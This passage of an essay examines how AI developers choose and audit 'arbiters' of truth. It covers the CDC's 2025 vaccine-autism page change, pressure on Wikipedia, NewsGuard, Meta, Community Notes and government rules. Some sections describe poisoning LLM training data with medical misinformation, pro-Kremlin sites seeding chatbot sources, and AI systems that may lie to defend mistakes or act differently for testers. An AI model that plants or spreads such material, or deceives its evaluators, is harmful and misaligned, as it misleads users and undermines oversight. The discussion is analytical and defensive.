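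Capture also simultaneously affects every system that defers to the arbiter. If ten chatbots each have their own checker, and each checker independently gets a claim wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least six of the ten are wrong together is about three in a million. If all ten defer to one arbiter with the same 5% error rate, the chance that all ten are wrong together is 5%. The average number of wrong chatbots is the same in both cases, but with a shared arbiter, a user can't catch the error by comparing chatbots. Someone who controls the arbiter can also choose which claim the chatbots get wrong.

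A captured arbiter's mistakes, unlike a noisy one's, are predictable once somebody knows the direction of the pressure. If an agency would suggest a link between vaccines and autism whatever the evidence, that suggestion has a likelihood ratio near 1 and a developer can ignore it. If the same agency said that a vaccine was safe, the statement would be unusually strong evidence because it would go against the pressure.

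### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its page on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). The page had said that studies showed no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient. *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, compares the two versions. In the new version, the CDC called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that a link with infant vaccines was still possible, and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The CDC also removed scientific reviews of vaccines from its website.

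The old headline, "Vaccines do not cause autism", was accurate, but it too stayed on the page for political reasons. It remained at the top with an asterisk and, according to a footnote, was kept because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped Robert F. Kennedy Jr. become health secretary.

The health department said it was updating the page to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science", Good Morning America reported. The page itself gave a second reason, that federal agencies had spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy, according to Capital News Service (2025). *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked*, by the American advocacy group ACSH, reports that the page also invoked the Data Quality Act, a law on the quality of information that federal agencies publish, and that Kennedy later confirmed he had personally ordered the change.

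Fierce Biotech's *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence* quotes the page's main argument, that no studies show that any of 20 recommended doses of seven infant vaccines "do not cause autism". Researchers have studied some vaccines more than others, and no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. An agency that required such proof could never call anything safe, but a study can show how large an effect could be. The MMR vaccine has the most evidence, though it is not among the seven because American children first receive it at about a year old. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported that, among 657,461 Danish children, those who had the MMR vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. An increase of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with that result.

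The page nevertheless also cast doubt on the MMR vaccine by questioning major studies, including a widely cited Danish one from 2002, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*.

Scientists objected to both the procedure and the conclusion. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to 40 high-quality studies of 5.6 million people in seven countries. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August, told CIDRAP that the agency's scientists had no part in the change. Daniel Jernigan, who left the same month, said Kennedy seemed to have moved to "decision-based evidence making", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Both left before November, so they may not have seen the decision first-hand, but Kennedy's confirmation that he ordered the change supports their account.

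They disagreed about how far the damage went. Maureen Durkin, an epidemiologist at the University of Wisconsin, told The Transmitter that most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. Eric Fombonne, a psychiatrist, said he would no longer trust any CDC finding unless the agency had specified the analysis beforehand and released all the data and code. Hviid advised more scepticism but said that good people still worked there. A developer also has to choose between distrusting one page and distrusting the whole agency.

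### What has happened to the page since

In December 2025, the CDC's vaccine advisers saw a presentation that included a 2010 study linking hepatitis B vaccination of newborn boys to autism. They then voted to stop recommending the vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. A journal retracted the study on 21 May 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*). According to the retraction notice, the study was based on only 31 autism cases and overstated its conclusion. Both authors disagreed with the retraction. One of them, Melody Goodman, said they had never meant the paper to be the final word and had called for larger studies, which others have since done.

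The CDC revised its page in late July 2026, though not because of the retraction, to add that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism. Cassidy, who had been holding out, then agreed to support Erica Schwartz, the president's nominee to lead the agency. The revised page still cited the retracted study, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The CDC also kept its statement that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*.

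A Senate committee advanced Erica Schwartz's nomination to be CDC director on 30 July (CBS News, *Senate committee advances Dr. Erica Schwartz to be Trump's CDC director*), and by August she was director. That month, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that the administration was carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, which the president had publicly blamed for a rise in autism. Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

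An auditor can learn more from the timing of these edits than from their wording. A retraction should prompt a change to a scientific page, but two months later the CDC had not acted on this one. The July edit came during a negotiation over a nomination.

### What a pipeline would have copied

A program that read only the CDC page's headline would have recorded that vaccines do not cause autism, while one that read the first line would have recorded that nobody can say so. Other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still said there was no link, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025), so a retrieval system's answer could also depend on which page it found. A platform with a rule like YouTube's, which bars dangerous claims that contradict local health authorities, would have had trouble determining the American authority's position.

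Slow updating is usually a weakness, but it helps when an authority has been captured. A model that finished training before November 2025 had learnt the CDC's old verdict along with the many studies behind it, while a chatbot that searched the CDC's website could have retrieved the new version the day it appeared. Faster updating lowers a developer's risk of relying on outdated verdicts but raises the risk of relying on those of a captured authority.

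A developer can test whether a chatbot's answers changed when the page did by asking the same questions in fresh conversations and comparing the replies with dated ones from before the change. Running the test with retrieval on and off would separate the effect of the new page from that of a new model. The questions should be neutral and include both "What does the CDC say about vaccines and autism?", whose correct answer changed with the page, and "Do vaccines cause autism?", whose correct answer stayed the same. If the chatbot changes both answers, it is treating whatever the agency says as true.

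### Pressure on Wikipedia and its editors

People who want to change what Wikipedia presents as fact put pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts it, or on the volunteers who write it, because no government minister can change its articles by appointing a new head.

In the United States, this pressure grew during 2025. In January, The Forward reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify Wikipedia editors whom it accused of antisemitic editing. In April, Ed Martin, then the interim federal prosecutor for Washington, accused the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, of letting foreign actors spread propaganda, and questioned its tax-exempt status. In August, two Republican members of the House Oversight Committee asked for records that included identifying details of editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had disciplined.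 Senator Ted Cruz asked about ideological bias in October.

Some of this scrutiny is reasonable, because organised groups do try to slant articles and a charity with this much influence should expect questions about how it deals with them. But lawmakers can investigate that without learning editors' names. Many volunteers depend on anonymity, and courts in Saudi Arabia and Belarus have sentenced people who edited Wikipedia.

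Lawsuits can remove material from Wikipedia, as happened in India. In 2024 the news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, over an article describing accusations that ANI had served as a government propaganda tool. The Delhi High Court pressed the foundation to identify the editors involved, and in October 2024 it ordered the foundation to take down a separate article about the case itself. The foundation complied. India's Supreme Court set aside the takedown order in May 2025. For the roughly seven months in between, a developer would have been wrong to take the absence of a Wikipedia article on the case as evidence that there was nothing noteworthy to report.

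Insiders can capture an encyclopedia too. A 2021 report commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that a small group of administrators had controlled Croatian Wikipedia for most of the previous decade and used it to promote far-right accounts of history. Croatia's education minister had warned students against the site in 2013. Volunteer editing therefore offers less protection in smaller language editions, where a few determined people can outnumber everyone else. A developer who has audited only English Wikipedia shouldn't assume that other editions are equally reliable.

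Wikipedia's public edit history makes many changes easy to trace, which is an advantage over an agency's website. But it doesn't show when volunteers hold back edits out of fear. An auditor can look for indirect signs of this, such as experienced editors abandoning a subject soon after a threat, or well-sourced criticism disappearing from articles about one government but not from similar articles about others.

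### Planting propaganda in chatbots' sources

Some propaganda campaigns publish material meant to be read by software more than by people. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages, attracts few human readers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suggested in early 2025 that its purpose might be to get those claims into the data that language models are trained on or search.

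Two measurements of the network's effect that year gave very different results. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and reported in March that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. In August, researchers including Maxim Alyukov and Mykola Makhortykh published a test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Those chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, often while calling the claims unverified or disputed.

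Part of the gap comes from NewsGuard's standard method, which mixes neutral questions with leading ones and with requests from someone who wants to spread the claim. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in high figures. The August test used fewer chatbots and a small set of questions, so its 5% isn't a general error rate either.

The two teams also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly when there is a *data void*, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. They think the chatbot cites propaganda because it finds nothing else, and that deliberate manipulation of the model has little to do with it. That would explain both results. Suppose 2% of questions fall into data voids, and a chatbot repeats false claims on half of those questions and 1% of the others. A test of ordinary questions would report about 2%, while a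 test of only data void questions would report 50%.

But this is only partly reassuring, because a campaign can create the void itself by inventing a story about an obscure town or official. In either case, the remedy is a reliable account that fills the void. The more recent NPR and NewsGuard test fits this explanation, since chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda that fact-checkers had already covered.

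Material that enters a model through training is harder to find than material it retrieves, which leaves citations an auditor can inspect. In a study in Nature Medicine in January 2025, researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting model gave more harmful medical answers but scored about as well as a clean model on standard tests. The models were small, and the researchers controlled the training data, which real attackers would not. The researchers caught about 92% of the harmful passages by comparing models' answers with a curated database of medical relationships. An outside reference was therefore a good defence against planted text, provided nobody had captured the reference.

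Officials can also pressure the scientific journals that other arbiters rely on. On 11 June 2026 Kennedy demanded that the journal Toxicology Reports explain why it had removed a paper on vaccines and sudden infant death, according to *RFK Jr. questions retraction of study linking autism and vaccines* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Journals should explain such decisions, and Kennedy argued that the public has a right to know who makes them. But because he oversees much of America's medical research funding, his demand might make an editor less willing to retract a bad paper.

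### Saved copies and alerts

The dated copies used to track lag are also a developer's easiest defence against capture, provided that software reports every change. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* described the CDC's revision as quiet, so a developer who waited for an announcement could have missed it. According to Pharmacy Times, an archived copy of the earlier page survives, but a developer shouldn't count on somebody else having kept one.

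People have to read the alerts. If a developer watches 5,000 pages and each changes four times a year, reviewers will get about 55 alerts a day, which will take them four and a half hours at five minutes each. Watching only headlines would save most of that time, but it would have caught only an asterisk in the CDC's change. It is better to have a model compare the meaning of the old and new text and send a person only the reversals, new doubts and deletions.

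The software should also compare each page with a copy from a year or more ago, because a series of small edits can reverse a verdict even if no single edit looks important. The arbiter's rules and membership need monitoring too, because a change in them can precede a change in the verdicts. In July 2026, the health department rewrote the charters of two federal advisory committees, going well beyond routine renewal, according to CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*.

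If a developer goes back to a saved copy of an authority's page after a suspicious change, that copy can become outdated. The CDC's old statement on autism is still sound, but a saved page on circulating flu strains would soon be useless.

### Comparison across countries

One government rarely controls another country's health agency, so comparing agencies can reveal capture. In December 2025 the World Health Organization's committee on vaccine safety reviewed 31 recent studies and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism, so a comparison would have shown that the CDC's position differed. The agencies read many of the same studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but detecting capture requires only that they answer to different governments.

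Developers should compare agencies' factual claims separately from their recommendations. Denmark has long offered hepatitis B vaccine only to newborns at particular risk, while the United States recommended it for all newborns until December 2025. The difference reflected local infection rates and policy, but an alarm triggered by any difference in vaccine schedules would have flagged one of the two countries for decades. An agency that disagrees with the others may also be right. When WHO denied that COVID was airborne, a developer who trusted it over national agencies that advised airborne precautions would have been wrong.

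Capture is rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose one in 200 changed verdicts results from capture, and the comparison flags 90% of those but also 5% of honest changes. Only about 8% of the flagged changes will then result from capture. An alarm should therefore prompt a specialist's review, not an automatic suspension.

### Reasons and evidence along with the verdict

Checking whether a changed verdict cites sound new evidence can make the alarm much more useful. Suppose 90% of captured changes cite none, compared with 10% of honest ones. If the two tests are independent, a flagged change that also fails this one has about a 45% chance of resulting from capture. So a developer should store the studies behind each verdict and check which are new when the verdict changes.

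Software can do some of this work, such as checking every cited study against a list of retractions, which would have flagged the CDC's hepatitis B citation in May 2026. Specialists have to do the rest, because a captured agency can cite many weak studies that each take a few minutes to add and perhaps hours to assess.

Fombonne's conditions, which amount to a plan fixed in advance with full data and code, would be much harder to fake. But a developer that required them of every arbiter would rule out many good ones. Drug regulators rely on confidential patient records, and a fact-checker may have promised a source anonymity. The conditions make more sense as a way for an arbiter that has lost some credibility to earn back trust.

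### A rule fixed in advance for suspending an arbiter

If a developer waits until a controversy to decide whether to drop an arbiter, every option will look political. A rule written beforehand could suspend an arbiter's verdicts on a subject if three things are true:

1. The arbiter has reversed, deleted or cast doubt on a statement of fact.
2. Specialists outside the arbiter and its government find no new evidence that justifies the change.
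3. There is a specific sign of outside control, such as an order from a politician, a threat, or the exclusion of the staff who normally review the evidence.

During a suspension, the pipeline would stop using the arbiter's new verdicts on that subject as labels, rewards or filters. The chatbot could still report what the arbiter says, with the date, and explain where the evidence differs from it. The rule should also specify the replacements, a review date, and the conditions for ending the suspension.

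The CDC's change would have met all three conditions within days. The July 2026 revision would not have ended the suspension, because the page kept both the disputed statement and the retracted study. Limiting the suspension to vaccine safety would fit Durkin's point that the agency's other autism pages were mostly sound. But it would leave the developer exposed if the interference spread unnoticed.

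People who depended on the CDC have already made similar decisions without a rule. Many paediatricians stopped sending families to its website, and some wrote their own guidance (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*). ASAN (2025), an organisation run by autistic people, told its community to use the American Academy of Pediatrics and four other named sources instead. A dozen states passed laws to protect childhood vaccine recommendations from federal changes. Such replacements can restore accuracy but leave people without a common reference, and families in neighbouring states may now get different official advice.

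Someone who knows about a suspension rule can evade it by making changes gradually or by inventing a scientific pretext for each one. A developer with government contracts may also hesitate to apply the rule to that government's agencies.

### Whether suspension makes the developer the judge of truth

The obvious objection is that a developer who can suspend an arbiter never really deferred to it. If the developer follows the CDC only until the two disagree, it has relied on its own judgment all along, and citing the CDC only makes that judgment look more respectable.

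One reply is that the developer would be judging how the arbiter reached its verdict, not whether the verdict is true. It doesn't take an expert on autism to see that a politician ordered a change or that a page cites a retracted study. This reply works for the third condition but only partly for the second, because deciding whether new evidence justifies a change requires assessing that evidence. The developer could hand that decision to outside specialists, but would still choose the specialists.

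The developer also cannot avoid the question. If it keeps following the CDC, it has chosen to pass on the new doubt. If it labels the question "not yet settled", it gives whoever ordered the change much of what they wanted, since the only claim on the revised page is that the question is open. The objection is right that no arbiter can make this choice for the developer.

A rule can still limit how freely the developer chooses. The developer can publish the rule before knowing whom it will affect, have people outside the company apply it, and publish each decision with its reasons so that the suspended arbiter can reply. It can also test the rule on past cases. A good rule would have flagged the CDC's change in November 2025 but not WHO's in December 2021, when WHO first called the ordinary spread of COVID airborne, because the evidence supported that change. The test should include cases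 in which the developer would have gained from a suspension, such as a regulator's finding that one of its own products was unsafe. If the rule would have let the developer drop that regulator, the developer should rewrite it.

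## Establishing who has standing to judge

Even if a developer chose an accurate arbiter, kept its verdicts current and caught every attempt at capture, people might object that nobody gave the arbiter the right to judge them. The philosopher David Estlund states this objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

### What accuracy leaves out

Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them. A doctor who is right about a treatment still needs the patient's permission. An arbiter needs little standing if readers can ignore its verdicts, but more if a verdict cuts a site's advertising income or shapes every answer a popular chatbot gives. The people affected then include the chatbot's users and the writers and publishers whose claims the arbiter judges.

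People who ask whether an arbiter has standing to judge usually want some mixture of consent, neutrality, openness, appeal and accountability. Consent is the hardest to get. Someone who installs NewsGuard's browser extension has agreed to see its ratings, but someone whose chatbot relies on those ratings may not know they exist, and the publishers never agreed to be rated. Requiring every publisher's consent would let the worst ones opt out. A more realistic demand is that users can see which arbiter a product relies on and choose another.

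Neutrality can mean applying the same rule to everyone or reaching similar results for each side. When one side makes more false claims, the same rule will usually produce different results. If an arbiter explains its decisions and allows appeals, people can check its reasons and contest mistakes, which helps them tell whether it is biased. But the value of an appeal depends on who hears it, and in Meta's fact-checking programme, publishers disputed a rating with the same fact-checker that had issued it.

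Accountability means somebody can correct or replace an arbiter that judges badly. It can conflict with the other demands. The US health agencies answer to elected politicians, which gives the public some control over them, but it also let a politician order the change to the CDC's page on vaccines and autism.

Fair procedure seems to affect whether people accept a decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their view of the police and courts depended more on fair treatment than on getting the result they wanted. But acceptance isn't the same as legitimacy, because people can accept an arbiter that flatters them or reject a fair one that someone has lied to them about.

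### The "Truthful AI" proposal

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues proposed institutions that would meet several of these demands. They wanted AI systems to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard doesn't require proof that the system meant to deceive or that the statement did harm.

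Evaluators first decide how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known by the time they rule. They then decide whether an AI system could have avoided the error when the statement was made. One method is to compare the statement with the output of similar systems in the same situation. For example, a shop's chatbot might claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only UVB. That claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have answered more accurately or said they didn't know.

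In the other method, the evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement counts as negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.3.

| Statement | Evaluators | Benchmark systems | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light | 0.1 | 0.1 | Negligent falsehood |
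| A product is safe, said just before the maker revealed a hidden defect | 0.05 | 0.8 | False but not negligent |
| "COVID is airborne", said in spring 2020 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Negligent falsehood, although true |

The last row is a problem because a system can break the standard by making a true claim before the authorities accept it. Evans and colleagues noted that a high standard would be harder to meet for a health agency using AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID was airborne than for a carmaker quoting fuel consumption. Their main remedy is to allow almost any claim that carries suitable caveats. For example, a system could say that the evidence seems to favour airborne spread but that the main health authorities disagree. They also want evaluators to treat many rulings as provisional, keep reviewing them, and where feasible cancel the penalty if a statement turns out to be true.

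Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. A certifier would test an AI system before release, estimating how often it states negligent falsehoods and searching for the worst ones. No system is likely to pass a test that demands perfection, so Evans and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement that a system must not lie to defend a mistake it has made. The certifier could check this by asking follow-up questions and seeing whether the system changes its answer when given contrary evidence.

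Certifying a system before release has two weaknesses. If the system states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, the certifier needs thousands of inputs just to measure the rate. The system might also be truthful with testers but not with real users, who behave differently. An adjudicator would therefore rule on statements that people challenge after release. Cheap software could handle most complaints by predicting what a full investigation would find, leaving money for expert panels or juries of ordinary people to decide the hardest cases. The developer could present evidence, and in at least some cases the adjudicator would publish its reasoning in detail.

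These procedures provide a hearing, openness and a way to correct mistakes. The proposal doesn't settle whether certification would require developers' consent. It could be voluntary, with developers seeking it to win customers, or an app store or a government could require it. Evans and colleagues also suggest several standards. People of all political views might trust a strict standard covering only systems that mostly avoid controversy, even if they trusted a looser standard less.

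The same paper warns that politicians could capture the adjudicating body by appointing sympathetic judges. Later rulings might then rely on earlier biased ones as precedents, or on AI systems that the biased judges had certified as truthful, so the bias could outlast the people who introduced it. The paper treats a rule that stops AI systems from expressing an opinion, however many caveats they attach, as a warning sign of capture. Having several evaluating bodies would make it harder for one group to control all of them, but more likely that somebody captures at least one.

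Critics of having a body judge what is true often point to claims that fact-checkers got wrong. Proponents reply that any such body will make some mistakes, and that it should be judged on its record across all statements, including the easy ones, compared with the alternatives. Most questions people ask aren't controversial, so such a body could do a lot of good without touching politics.

An arbiter's overall record is a good answer to someone who would abolish fact-checking because of a few bad rulings, but it doesn't establish standing. A good overall record can hide many bad rulings on one subject, as it did for the arbiter captured on vaccines, and people most want to know why an arbiter gets to decide when the dispute is political and bitter. The record is still a reason to use the arbiter on other subjects.

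### Meta and its American fact-checkers

Meta began paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016, partly because it didn't want to decide what was true itself. On 7 January 2025 it announced it would end the programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that experts' own biases had affected which claims they checked and how, and that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a tool for censorship. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created.

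The fact-checkers answered that they had never removed a post, because Meta decided what to do with their ratings. Meta had also exempted politicians' own statements from fact-checking, so fact-checkers could not rate some of the most influential claims. The timing made many people doubt Meta's stated reasons. Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency and had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When a reporter asked, Trump said Meta was "probably" responding to his threats.

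Meta was right that many Americans didn't accept the fact-checkers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tended to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats. Research on which claims fact-checkers choose to check gives some reason for concern, but it can't show that their rulings were biased. Meta's announcement gave no figures for how often the ratings were wrong.

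Warning labels also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers. In experiments with Americans, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. So distrust reduced the labels' effect by about half, which is a good reason to try to earn more trust but a weak reason to drop the labels.

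Meta ended the programme without having to persuade any outside body that this was justified. A contract that a developer can't end at will would give users better evidence of an arbiter's independence than a statement of principles would.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since the company's founding in 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then sued the agency in February 2026.

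NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the company's ratings are fair. NewsGuard publishes its nine criteria, explains each score, and invites publishers to comment before it releases a rating. It says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its staff. It denies favouring the left, and points out that Fox News outscores MSNBC and that the conservative Daily Caller outscores the liberal Daily Kos. Within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias in their favour.

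NewsGuard's procedures are better than most arbiters', but the evidence of its neutrality is weaker than it looks. The company picked the comparisons itself, and an arbiter can attract complaints from both sides while still leaning towards one. To test for bias, someone would have to re-rate a random sample of sites without knowing their names or NewsGuard's scores.

In April 2026 the FTC accused the largest advertising agencies of colluding, through their trade associations, on a common "brand safety floor". A site that fell below the floor for "misinformation" risked losing advertising from all of them at once. The commission alleged that firms like NewsGuard used the misinformation label to cut off money from disfavoured political views. The government's best argument is that if every large buyer applies the same standard, a publisher who thinks the standard is wrong has nobody else to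 sell to. That is a fair complaint even if the ratings are accurate.

However, the remedy goes further than ending collusion. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the settlements stop the agencies from directing advertisers' money based on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard says this amounts to a government blacklist and that Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low rating, urged officials to act. With one commissioner recused, a single vote authorised the April complaint. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, which it called the last of the "Big Six" agencies.

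The courts haven't settled who is right. The commission withdrew its demand for records on 16 April 2026, saying the settlements had made it unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had added to the harm and that it still needed a court order against the commission. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the commission was using its powers to suppress journalism, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges have questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered. The appeal appears to be still undecided.

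Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, has so far had more success against a similar demand for its records. It won an order blocking the demand, and the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

The settlements bind advertising agencies, so an AI developer can still use NewsGuard's ratings. But the competition argument would also apply to chatbots if all the large developers excluded the same sites. A developer can reduce that problem by choosing its sources independently of its rivals, telling publishers why it excluded them, and giving them a way to contest the decision.

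### Truth as a condition of federal contracts

The US government has also set a standard of truthfulness for the AI it buys. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", language models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

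Supporters can say that a customer may ask for accurate and impartial products, and that the order lets companies sell what they like to everyone else. Critics reply that the order is partisan because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out. Accuracy and impartiality could both be reasonable requirements if a trusted judge applied them, so a lot depends on who decides whether a model complies.

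Each federal agency that buys an AI model judges whether it meets the government's principles for unbiased AI. Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the executive order behind these principles in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo names no body to rule on whether a statement is true and sets no test that a model must pass. Agencies judge from documents instead. They must request at least the developer's acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; user guides; and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

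An agency can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, where practical. Contracts must let the agency cancel if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

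This arrangement keeps any single office from deciding what is true for the whole government, and the paperwork is light enough for a small vendor to manage. But an agency can be both the customer and the judge in a dispute about its own statements. Suppose the health department buys a chatbot, and an employee complains that it says vaccines don't cause autism. The department would decide whether that answer was truthful, even though its own secretary ordered the CDC's page changed. Another agency could reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

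A vendor that lost a contract could challenge the termination under ordinary procurement law. But the memo doesn't require agencies to publish their findings, so other vendors and the public might never learn what an agency had counted as untrue. Vendors may find it safer to make a model hedge on any subject that an important customer disputes.

### Accuracy under China's rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public. A draft from that April required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version instead requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truthfulness and accuracy of their training data.

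A technical standard from February 2024 explains how providers should test their models. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. For medical information and some other sensitive services, the risks listed in the standard include content that seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding.

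This resembles the certification that Evans and colleagues proposed, and it has strengths. Providers know what they must test before release, the limit on refusals keeps them from passing by refusing every question, and the Measures require a channel for public complaints. A government can also reasonably argue that a company should be accountable for what its product tells millions of people.

Accuracy is only one of the Measures' requirements, and not the strongest. They also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or harms the country's image. A model could therefore break the rules by accurately describing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but not by refusing to discuss them. No body independent of the government decides such cases. If a developer elsewhere trained a model on the output of one that had passed these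 tests, the new model would inherit the omissions along with the facts.

### Community Notes and agreement across a divide

Community Notes tries to avoid appointing an arbiter at all. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. A simple majority would let the larger political camp win every time, so the software looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022) described the method when the project was called Birdwatch. The software predicts each rating as

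predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. A rater and a note with the same slant produce a higher prediction. What remains is i_n, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics, and in the published version a note generally needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

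The table compares two notes rated by 80 people in one camp (f_u = 1) and 20 in the other (f_u = −1). It sets μ + i_u at 0.2 for everyone and leaves out a correction the real system makes when it has few ratings.

| | Larger camp finds it helpful | Smaller camp finds it helpful | Simple average | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.30 | No |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | Yes |

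X shows readers the bridging note, even though the partisan note would win a vote. This is a clever answer to the demand for neutrality. X also publishes the code and ratings, so outsiders can check the results.

The notes that appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) examined 205 notes on the subject and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But agreement across a divide is a demanding filter that doesn't test for truth. Both camps can share a mistake, and a correct note won't appear if one camp refuses to accept it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election that had accurate notes. X wasn't showing the notes to all users on 209 of those posts (74%).

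Notes also tend to appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that a note cut reposts made after it appeared by about 46%, but cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had already happened. Meta's version also started slowly. By September 2025, its American contributors had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published roughly 900 of them (6%).

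Community Notes, like fact-checkers, corrects Republicans more often than Democrats. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found that it flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Raters with different viewpoints had to agree on each note, so the gap is hard to attribute to left-leaning raters. Anyone who objected to fact-checkers only because they corrected Republicans more often would have to object to Community Notes too.

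In July 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes. People still rate the notes, and an AI-written note has to pass the same test as any other. AI writers can help cover more posts, since software can draft a note within minutes on a post that no volunteer has noticed. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X and found that raters of differing viewpoints tended to prefer its notes to human-written ones on the same posts.

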